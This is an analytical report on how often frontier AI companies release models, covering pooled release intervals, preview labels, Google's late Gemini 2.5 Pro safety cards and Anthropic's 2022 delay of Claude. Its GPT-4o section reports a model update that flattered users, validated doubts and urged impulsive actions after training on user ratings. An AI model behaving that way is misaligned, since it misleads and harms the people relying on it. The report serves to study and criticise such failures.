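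The interval between whole-number releases doesn't show how often customers get a better model, because a company can call a model whatever it likes and a new whole number doesn't mark a fixed amount of progress. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra the same score on its general index as GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the previous model, according to Willison, although Astra was far better at security tasks. Whole numbers are still a useful check on the other counts because companies use them sparingly. They support the claim that OpenAI sped up between 2025 and 2026, but give little support for the same claim about Anthropic.

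### Counting several companies together

The most striking published figures are pooled intervals, which count the days from one flagship release to the next across a group of companies. A pooled interval can shrink even if no company changes its pace.

Suppose company *i* releases flagships at a rate of *r*ᵢ per day. Over *T* days it makes *r*ᵢ*T* releases, and the whole group makes the sum of these. Dividing *T* by that total gives the mean pooled interval:

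$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{\sum_i r_i}$$

If two companies each release a flagship model every 180 days, a new one appears every 90 days on average. With five such companies, the average interval is 36 days. Releases are then two and a half times as frequent, even though each company releases models at the same rate as before.

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases between March 2023 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. The average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 up to mid-July. If the trend continued, there would be one new frontier model a day by about 2029. Segreto warns against taking this at face value and says the pooled figures largely reflect how many companies are releasing models.

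Segreto's company averages suggest that this is only partly right. OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29. With these averages, the formula gives a pooled interval for the two companies of about 55 days in 2024 and 16 in 2026. That is a fall of 71%, compared with 72% for all seven companies. OpenAI and Anthropic made roughly half of the releases in both years.

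Models seem to come out almost daily because several companies are releasing them, though no single company releases nearly that often. The number of companies explains little of the acceleration since 2024, because the two leaders sped up about as much as the group did. The arrival of new companies probably mattered more among the other five, and more in 2023, when xAI released its first model.

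Segreto's company averages for 2026 are also well below the intervals in the tables above, presumably because the list includes more of each company's models. (The article has at least one error. It gives the wait between GPT-3 and GPT-4 as 29 months, which is the figure for GPT-4 to GPT-5.) Both sets of figures show a large fall between 2024 and 2025. For 2026, Segreto still finds a clear fall at OpenAI, but the flagship release dates don't show one.

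Segreto extends each company's own trend and projects daily releases from Anthropic by about 2031 and from OpenAI by 2033, but gives a good reason to doubt that the intervals will keep halving. Some of the recent shortening came from companies learning to release small improvements as they were ready, instead of saving them for a large annual launch. A company can make that change only once, so another halving would need something else, such as faster training or AI that does more of the research.

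The mean gap can also be misleading because releases tend to bunch together. If five releases are separated by gaps of 2, 2, 2 and 90 days, the mean gap is 24 days and the median is 2. Bunching hardly affects Segreto's figure for 2026, since the median gap was 7 days and the mean was 8. But the figure covers only about half a year, which may have been unusually busy.

Epoch AI uses a stricter rule and counts only models that score higher than every earlier model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since early 2024, a new model has done this about every seven weeks. This figure excludes the many flagship models that didn't set a record.

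### Which companies have sped up

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) looked at companies one at a time to test a remark by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. Mollick had suggested that if AI was starting to help build better AI, the companies where this was happening should release products faster and faster, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be doing so.

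SwiftAlerts counted major releases from the start of 2023 to June 2026, and then calculated how many each company had made in the latest four quarters:

| Company | Releases since 2023 | Releases in latest four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

Anthropic's yearly release rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. SwiftAlerts concluded that only these two of the five were accelerating. It acknowledged that extra funding, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern as AI that improves itself.

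The finding about Anthropic and OpenAI agrees with the dates in the tables, but the counting rule is less strict than it sounds. SwiftAlerts excluded "point releases" so that companies would get no credit for inflating their version numbers, yet its list of major versions includes GPT-5.5 and Claude models up to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's count of six releases in a year depends on models such as Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and excluding them would remove most of its acceleration.

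The counts are also small, and OpenAI's five releases are only one more than Google's four. If a company released models at random times but averaged four a year, its yearly count would typically be between two and six. Companies plan their releases, so real counts vary less, but delaying one release from June to July can still change a yearly count of four by a quarter. A rate over the latest four quarters can even fall on a day with no release, because an older release no longer falls within that period. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are more convincing than the rest mainly because they rose for several years and other counts agree.

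Published counts disagree about Google. SwiftAlerts found that Google's pace was flat through 2025 and then jumped in the second quarter of 2026, while Segreto, writing a month later, found that Google's average gap between releases had widened in 2026. They may have classified the same releases differently. Epoch AI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025. Gemini 3 Pro followed 232 days later, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days after that. Google's next release was Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 19 May 2026. Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper line, but this one scored 154.9 on the ECI, against 155.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google was releasing a flagship every three months if Gemini 3.5 Flash counts as one, but the gap was longer if only the Pro models count.

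Gemini 4 made the interval between frontier releases harder to measure. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public on 10 November 2026 and introduced Gemini 4 Neon eight days later. According to Willison, Google recommends Carbon for the hardest projects, but Neon scores one point higher on the Artificial Analysis index in Google's own comparison. Counting Neon as a new frontier release because of that one point would give an absurdly short interval of eight days.

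SwiftAlerts and Segreto both seem to be wrong that Meta had not released a frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025. Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, with an ECI of 154.6. That was about half a point below Google's best model at the time and nearly five points above DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and SwiftAlerts did count DeepSeek V4. In June, SwiftAlerts put Meta at zero releases a year, but Meta then released updates to Muse Spark on 9 July, 5 August and 2 September, at intervals of 27 and 28 days. These updates were small, though Willison thought each one was a material improvement, at least at drawing.

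DeepSeek is the company most likely not to have sped up. SwiftAlerts describes DeepSeek's pace as a steady one release per quarter, which contradicts SwiftAlerts' own figure of two a year. Epoch dates V3.2 to 1 December 2025 and V4 Pro to 24 April 2026, 144 days later. An updated V4 Pro followed in August, after about 110 days. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend.

At the other extreme, LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* counts every variant as a release. Around the start of November 2026, it listed 32 releases in 180 days for OpenAI, 18 for Google and 16 for Anthropic. Counting only flagships over the same half-year puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, with five by the broad definition against two, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI sells each generation in several sizes and sometimes launches them separately. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026)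 reported that OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 19 days after Astra and on the same day as Opus 5.5. These matter to customers who care about price, but neither replaced Astra as OpenAI's most capable model.

Observers' impressions of release speed can also differ from the actual dates. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. Astra came 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6, a shorter interval than OpenAI's average since GPT-5. But in those 56 days Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and Meta had updated Muse Spark twice. OpenAI had not slowed down much, if at all, but releasing a new flagship every two months could now look slow compared with its rivals.

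## From numbered versions to previews and frequent updates

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the new version number, the public launch and the system card all came on the same day. A model can now reach the public before its safety report does, change without getting a new name, or appear in benchmark charts months before the public can use it. This is partly why counts of releases disagree so much. It also affects safety, because companies decide how much to test and publish partly based on what kind of release they think they are making.

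### The forms of release

The smallest kind of release is a dated snapshot, a copy of a model with a date in its name. In late 2024, Google released three experimental Gemini models in 22 days, labelled 1114 (14 November), 1121 (21 November) and 1206 (6 December). Snapshots let software developers keep using the version they have tested.

But a date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. On 6 May 2025 Google released a new snapshot of Gemini 2.5 Pro and sent all requests for the 25 March snapshot to the new one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* told developers that they didn't need to do anything to get the improved model. By Google's own figures, the new snapshot was better on two coding benchmarks and worse, mostly by a little, on every other benchmark reported for both snapshots. Its score on a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 86.7% to 83.0%.

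Companies also update the model behind a chatbot without renaming it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, but a count of flagship models includes GPT-4o only once. Users may have no way to tell that a model has changed. 9to5Google (2025) noted that the Gemini app did not indicate the change when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025.

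Point versions at least get a new number. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, 3.6 on 21 July, 3.7 on 13 August and 3.8 on 2 September, so the gaps between releases shrank from 63 days to 23 and then 20. Google calls these finished versions "stable" and says they usually don't change. But on 8 October, 56 days after 3.7 came out, Google began sending requests for 3.7 to 3.8.

Previews and early announcements split one release into two dates:

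| Model | First opened or shown | Finished version | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024, as o1-preview | 5 December 2024 | 84 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 20 December 2024, announcement only | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | 17 June 2025 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025, as a preview | None | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026, to selected partners | 13 October 2026 | 13 |

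o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The preview version could not browse the web or read uploaded files. If the preview counts as the release, o1 came 122 days after GPT-4o; if only the full version counts, it came 206 days after. The choice of date matters even more for o3, which OpenAI released 132 days after the full version of o1 but announced only 15 days after it.

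Gemini 3 Pro never left preview for developers. Google replaced it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a preview, which still had that label in July 2026, five months after its release. Google's most capable model was therefore always a preview from November 2025 until at least May 2026. Google released Gemini 4 Argon without a preview label (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). According to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026), Google had first shown the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

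### What developers gain

Google has given three reasons for releasing experimental models: to gather feedback, to get updates to developers quickly, and to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". The last reason means that Google released some models early partly to look fast, so its experimental releases may be an unreliable measure of how fast it was improving.

A preview can also rank on leaderboards early. The best-known leaderboard in 2025 was LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro entered in first place while it was still "experimental", and Google reported this in its launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* gives its score as 1437, ahead of 1406 for a GPT-4o snapshot from 26 March, the day after Gemini's launch. On this scale, a 31-point lead means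 voters would prefer the leader about 54% of the time. Because each snapshot gets its own entry, a company can regain a place with an update too small to justify a new version number.

An early announcement can bring similar publicity without any users. Google announced Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in May 2025 and published its benchmark scores, but Google's *Gemini 2.5* said the company was taking extra time for safety evaluations. Deep Think's model card is dated 1 August. Announcing a model early may make it easier to keep testing, since the company has already received some of the credit, but outsiders can't check the scores in the meantime.

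Previews are also easier to withdraw. Google reserved the right to swap an experimental model for another without notice and didn't guarantee that any of them would become a stable product. Gemini 2.0 Pro never became one, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Under a later policy, Google promises at least two weeks' notice before it shuts down a preview, but it gave eleven days for Gemini 3 Pro, from 26 February to 9 March 2026, as a developer pointed out in the discussion under Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. Others there complained that the replacement was often unavailable, or that it was worse at fiction or at Japanese.

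### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its term for a system card. Within days it extended access to all free users of its Gemini app, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap", according to TIME. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already called the release rather widespread for something "experimental" in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*.

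Google had promised at least three times to publish this kind of information. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists a White House pledge from July 2023, a G7 code of conduct from October 2023 and the commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The White House pledge covered major public releases of models more powerful than the best then available, and Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as such a model.

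On 2 April Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was coming. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, also told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that Google would publish a card when the model went into production. She described experimental releases as a limited way to collect feedback and improve a model first. That policy is sensible for a limited release, but Google had just given the model to everyone who used its free app.

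Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. It had a full page of benchmark scores but only five safety measurements, all from automated tests comparing the model with an older one, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke Google's content rules slightly less often and was better at following instructions safely. Google mentioned its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, but gave no results from those tests.

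Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have decided to withhold the results until the full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments.

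Google published the missing results on 28 April, 34 days after launch, in a much longer version of the card. Its framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. It also sets alert thresholds well below those levels as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels, but had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. In response, Google planned to test its models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

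Google's model cards don't show whether it knew about the cyber result before the launch. The first card listed the framework tests among evaluations held "prior to release". The 9 May version kept most of that sentence but dropped those three words. This may just be editing, since by then the card covered two snapshots. But Google also wrote in that version that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels. Under the framework, if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google can assume that its successors will stay below the critical level until the next regular round of tests. Google could therefore have followed its own policy and still launched Gemini 2.5 Pro before completing the dangerous-capability tests on it. Neither card gives the dates of the tests, so Bankston's first explanation remains possible.

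The two cards also report different safety results for the same March snapshot. The reported drop in unsafe responses to images, relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro, shrank from 4.2% in the first card to 0.8% in the second. The gain in following instructions safely shrank from 12.6% to 4.3%, while the result for text improved. Google attributed the changes to better evaluations. Whatever the cause, readers can't have learned much in April from safety measurements this unstable.

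In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI (2025), the campaign group that published the letter, argued that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not remove Google's safety obligations. The signatories also asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public gets access, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after 25 March.

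OpenAI also launched products without safety reports. It published one for Deep Research, a tool launched in February 2025, 22 days after the launch, and it published none for GPT-4.1 in April because, it said, this was "not a frontier model". But the model card for Google's next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, has the same date as the opening of its preview, which undermines the idea that a preview is too early for a safety report.

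### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, an update it had not planned to announce. It turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

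The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new way of scoring the model's answers during reinforcement learning, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

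- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress.
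- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They mostly worried about tone and style, and did not identify the problem as sycophancy.

OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings from users, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were among the measures it used to judge such trials. More users or a longer trial would not have fixed this, though a longer trial might have given people time to tire of the flattery.

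By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The speed of the reversal supports the case for learning from use, but within two days OpenAI had exposed its whole user base to a fault that some of its own testers had partly noticed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

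OpenAI more likely made the decision because it thought of the update as small than because a rival's launch hurried it, since nothing in its account suggests the latter. It published system cards for "big new launches" and tested for severe risks only when a model might be at the frontier. Afterwards it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add a test for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates and sometimes try them on volunteers first. It also concluded that no launch was "small", which seems right for a product with 500 million users.

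### What a preview label changes

A preview label is a poor guide to how many people can use a model. Google labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" while it was open to hundreds of millions of people, whereas Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In May 2025 Google changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's label in its app from "experimental" to "preview" and told 9to5Google that only the name had changed.

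The label means more to businesses. Google warns them that experimental models are typically unsuitable for products that customers rely on, and it limits how many requests they can send. The warning and limits probably keep such models out of some companies' software, but they don't help someone who asks the same model for medical advice in a free app. For that person, the label matters less than how many people have access, what the model can do and how quickly the company can withdraw it.

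Company safety policies put more weight on how much a model has changed, which is reasonable when updates are frequent. Google repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests on the May 2025 snapshot of Gemini 2.5 Pro and relied on the March results for the other dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the 3.6 card for much of the detail. Repeating every test every three weeks would be expensive and would mostly confirm the previous results. The danger is that several small changes add up to a large one, and Google's alert thresholds protect against this only if the regular tests keep up with the releases.

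Google's promises were voluntary in March 2025, and the law did not enforce them. Two laws have since begun to apply, and neither makes a general exception for previews. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. These duties apply once a company supplies a model commercially in the EU, even for free, and the Act's exemption for research and testing covers only work done before that. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, but it does not require a public safety report on the day of launch.

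California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to what the British parliamentarians wanted. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, so it would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update. It also exempts access given to outsiders primarily to develop or evaluate a model. A company could hardly claim this exemption for a free app with hundreds of millions of users, but it might for a preview open only to developers, especially if it had said the preview was meant to gather feedback.

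## The view that safety-focused companies resisted the pace

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it until 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. People who think safety-focused companies resisted the pace of releases rely heavily on this decision. Anthropic was a small start-up, and releasing the chatbot earlier might have made it famous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he held it back because he feared starting a race.

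### Amodei's two accounts

When Anthropic had about fifty employees, it finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, according to *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (Perrigo, 2024). Amodei told TIME that he kept testing it internally because he did not want to trigger a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He suspected that the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo thought it had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

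Amodei gave the other account in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. It waited until another company launched a chatbot, then decided that the race had begun and it could release its own. Amodei said that the world "probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

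The two accounts agree on the motive and the order of events, but Amodei sounded surer in 2026. Kamath had just told him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, and Amodei cited the decision as a reason to judge Anthropic by its actions.

Other accounts give different reasons for holding Claude back. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It gave this as an example of being careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which is close to Amodei's worry about a race. It said it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. A few months later, Roose (2023) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that employees had feared that people might misuse the model.

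Tom Brown, another co-founder, gave the least flattering account in a 2025 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. He said Anthropic did not know whether launching Claude would be good for the world and had not really thought through how it would have a good effect. Anthropic also lacked the servers to offer Claude to the public, and it "hesitated for too long" over building them because it was unsure about launching, according to the transcript in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*.

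These reasons could all be true, but Amodei's accounts leave out the shortage of servers, which greatly affects how much Anthropic gave up by waiting.

### Why a delay can show intent

Any company can say that it cares about safety, so the statement reveals little. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner argued in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) that Anthropic's delay revealed more because it cost the company something. They wrote the paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security. It describes four ways in which a signal can be costly:

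- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are part of the commitment from the start, such as the price of building test facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, such as the cost of continuing to verify what a system can do.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back over time, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

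The paper treats the delay as an installment cost, since Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited. It argues that the company showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. It describes GPT-4's system card as a less successful signal because ChatGPT's launch had overshadowed it. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and she later said that the board's conflict with Altman came to a head after the paper appeared (Fortune, 2024).

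The reasoning behind a costly signal can be written as a simple inequality. Let *R* be the revenue a company expects to lose by delaying, *B* the benefit it expects from looking responsible, and *V* the value it places on avoiding a race. A company that doesn't care about a race will delay only if *B* is greater than *R*. A company that does care will delay if *B* + *V* is greater than *R*. The delay therefore distinguishes between them only if

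$$B < R < B + V$$

A company gives up almost nothing by making a statement, so *R* is close to zero and both kinds of company will make one. A delay can distinguish them better, but only if the company expected to lose a substantial amount by delaying.

The loss Anthropic expected from waiting, *R*, may have been quite small in the summer of 2022, which makes the delay a weaker signal than it looks now. Perrigo's estimate of billions is what the decision cost in hindsight, and even OpenAI's staff had not foreseen how popular a chatbot would be. A company with no servers for a public launch would also have lost less by waiting than one that was ready.

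On the other hand, *B* was probably small too. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to look responsible, it would presumably have told the public that it was holding back a powerful chatbot, but it doesn't seem to have done so until March 2023. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) assesses signals by how hard they are to fake. A company can't easily fake a delay once outsiders know that the model existed, but it can easily give a better reason for the delay than the real one.

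Anthropic may also have recovered some of what the delay cost it. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety came to trust Amodei more than other executives because he had withheld Claude. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, described the company's essential bet as showing that "a safer technology makes more money". If that bet pays off, the delay will have cost Anthropic less overall, which would make the original decision less of a sacrifice, though not insincere.

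### Sparrow and the other withheld chatbots

Like Anthropic, Google-owned DeepMind had an unreleased chatbot. It described the chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022 and called it a research model and a proof of concept. DeepMind had used human feedback to train Sparrow to follow a set of rules and to back up factual answers with evidence from Google searches. People who tried to trick Sparrow still got it to break a rule 8% of the time. In January 2023 DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, told TIME that the company was considering a private beta that year and that it was right to be cautious. DeepMind never opened Sparrow to the public.

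Before ChatGPT, DeepMind was withholding Sparrow, and Google was withholding LaMDA, citing risks to its reputation. This supports the view that some AI developers were holding back, but it gives less support to the claim that safety-focused companies in particular were doing so, because neither company fits that definition. Since several developers kept their chatbots private in 2022, Anthropic's decision to do the same is not, by itself, strong evidence about its values.

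Still, Google's reasons don't explain Anthropic's choice. Anthropic had no search business to protect and very little public reputation to lose. A famous product would have been unusually valuable to a start-up that needed to raise large sums.

### How much time the delay gained

The accounts differ on how long Claude was available before ChatGPT. Brown remembered a version that worked inside the messaging service Slack about nine months before ChatGPT, which would be around March 2022. Anthropic dates the training to that spring. Perrigo puts Amodei's decision in late summer, about three months before ChatGPT. The accounts may refer to different versions of the model, or to different stages of one long decision.

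Amodei's estimate of a few months is reasonable as an upper limit. If Anthropic had launched Claude in late August 2022 and drawn the same reaction as ChatGPT, the race would have started about three months earlier. But Anthropic probably couldn't have drawn that reaction. ChatGPT took off because anyone could use it for free, whereas OpenAI's earlier release of similar models to developers had caused no panic at Google. A small release of Claude to businesses might have had just as little effect. In that case, the world gained less than three months, and perhaps nothing.

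By Amodei's account, Anthropic had held Claude back for fear of starting a race, and that reason disappeared when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. The fear therefore can't explain why Anthropic took another 104 days to open Claude to businesses. It probably spent that time on servers, testing and preparing a product, and would have needed time for the same work if it had decided to launch the previous summer. Part of the delay that people credit to restraint was therefore ordinary preparation. Brown's account complicates this, since Anthropic was short of servers partly because it had doubts about launching.

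Anthropic's release of Claude after a rival had launched is easier to defend, since waiting could no longer prevent a race. Amodei also told Roose that if Anthropic never shipped anything, the models people used would not be the safe ones. That argument became much stronger once millions of people were using ChatGPT. But it means Anthropic had decided only not to go first, a policy that can delay the start of a race but can't slow it afterwards.

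Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The comparison shows a weakness in what Anthropic did. Waiting for somebody else to launch first can prevent a race if the other companies know about it and are willing to do the same. Anthropic didn't announce that it was waiting, so its rivals didn't know there was any restraint to reciprocate. A public promise to wait might even have dispelled the false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch, which reportedly hastened ChatGPT's release.

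### What Anthropic did not hold back

Anthropic kept Claude from the public until March 2023, but some people outside the company had already used it. One of Brown's interviewers recalled that Y Combinator had the Slack version in its own workspace. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic* says that selected partners and researchers had access in late 2022. Such access can put pressure on rivals even without a launch, because they can learn what is possible and that a competitor may be close to selling it. It isn't known whether any of this reached OpenAI's executives and influenced them.

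Nor did Anthropic stop raising money or building models. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested about $500 million in the company in 2022. By July 2023 Anthropic had grown from roughly fifty employees to 160. A leaked fundraising document suggested that it wanted as much as $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the best then available, according to Roose. (Whether Anthropic had promised early supporters that it would not push the frontier is disputed.)

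Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to this combination of worry and growth. He told Roose that if a developer believes language models could threaten humanity's existence, the only responsible thing seems to be to stop building more advanced ones. Amodei repeated Anthropic's argument that safety research needs powerful models. He added that advances that make models more dangerous often help make them safer too, and that if every conscientious person stayed out, only careless people would build AI. These arguments for taking part in the race are compatible with having delayed one product, but they show that Anthropic resisted only the pace of releases, and only for a while, rather than the pace of development.

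In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one of them recalled discussing a cap on scaling with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, in late 2022. Under the cap, the company would have stopped making its models larger until it had solved certain safety problems. They came to think that a single stopping point made little sense and preferred a series of thresholds, each requiring tests and stronger safeguards. This became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy is much less restrictive than the original cap because it allows development to continue as long as the safeguards keep up.

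### What would confirm the motive

Amodei's defenders can reply that people should judge Anthropic's restraint by what the company knew at the time. In the summer of 2022, nobody at Anthropic could be sure that OpenAI would launch a chatbot within months, or that it would be so popular. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, Anthropic's delay might have kept the industry calm until the following spring. The attempt wasn't foolish or insincere just because a race began anyway.

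This is a good reply to the charge that the delay achieved nothing, but it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic made a great sacrifice. If nobody foresaw ChatGPT's popularity, nobody at Anthropic knew that it was giving up the lead in consumer AI. Anthropic could have expected a race without expecting to lose much money if it was worried mainly that Claude would impress other AI laboratories, which would have recognised a powerful model even if few customers did. Otherwise, the more confident Amodei was that releasing Claude would start a race, the more he must have known he was giving up by delaying it.

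Fear of a race was probably one reason for the delay. Anthropic's researchers had warned in a 2022 paper that commercial incentives would push companies to deploy large models without knowing what they could do. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, which *The Deferral Trap* describes, also fits this explanation. But neither the warning nor the later decision shows why Anthropic withheld Claude in 2022, or whether it would have launched it that summer if it had had the servers.

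A record from before 30 November 2022 could settle much of this. A memo and an audio recording document Google's reaction to ChatGPT, but the accounts of Anthropic's decision all date from after ChatGPT became famous. Amodei calls the decision "well documented", and internal records probably exist, because Brown says that Anthropic's staff discuss everything on Slack. The most useful record would be a message or board minute in which Anthropic gave fear of a race as its reason for waiting, estimated how soon it could have launched and what it would lose by waiting, and specified what would change the decision. If the messages from that summer were mostly about servers or misuse, Amodei's account would need revising.

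## The view that safety-focused companies followed a pace set by others

Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by waiting and had to decide whether to keep up. It justifies keeping up by arguing that a company that falls behind can't do much for safety. If this is right, safety-focused companies released models quickly mainly because their competitors left them little choice.

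### Why a cautious company might keep up

The argument has four steps:

1. Safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic gave several reasons for this in 2023, including that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.
2. Frontier models need a lot of money. In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected that year's frontier models to cost about $1 billion, and the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the next generation.
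3. The money depends on competitive products. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can pay for models out of other businesses, while Anthropic has to sell Claude or persuade investors that it will.
4. A company that falls behind therefore loses its research and its influence. It can't show competitors that strong safeguards are affordable, and governments have less reason to listen to it.

These steps support staying near the frontier better than they support any particular release interval. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei was still describing a balancing act between the company's mission and its survival. But by then Anthropic's survival can hardly have depended on releasing any one model a month sooner, though routinely releasing models a month late might have harmed it much more.

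The claim about influence has some support. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and says this encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies. OpenAI did so that December, before Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the best public model when it came out in early 2024. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic therefore seems to have influenced OpenAI without being in the lead, though it probably needed to be close.

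### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

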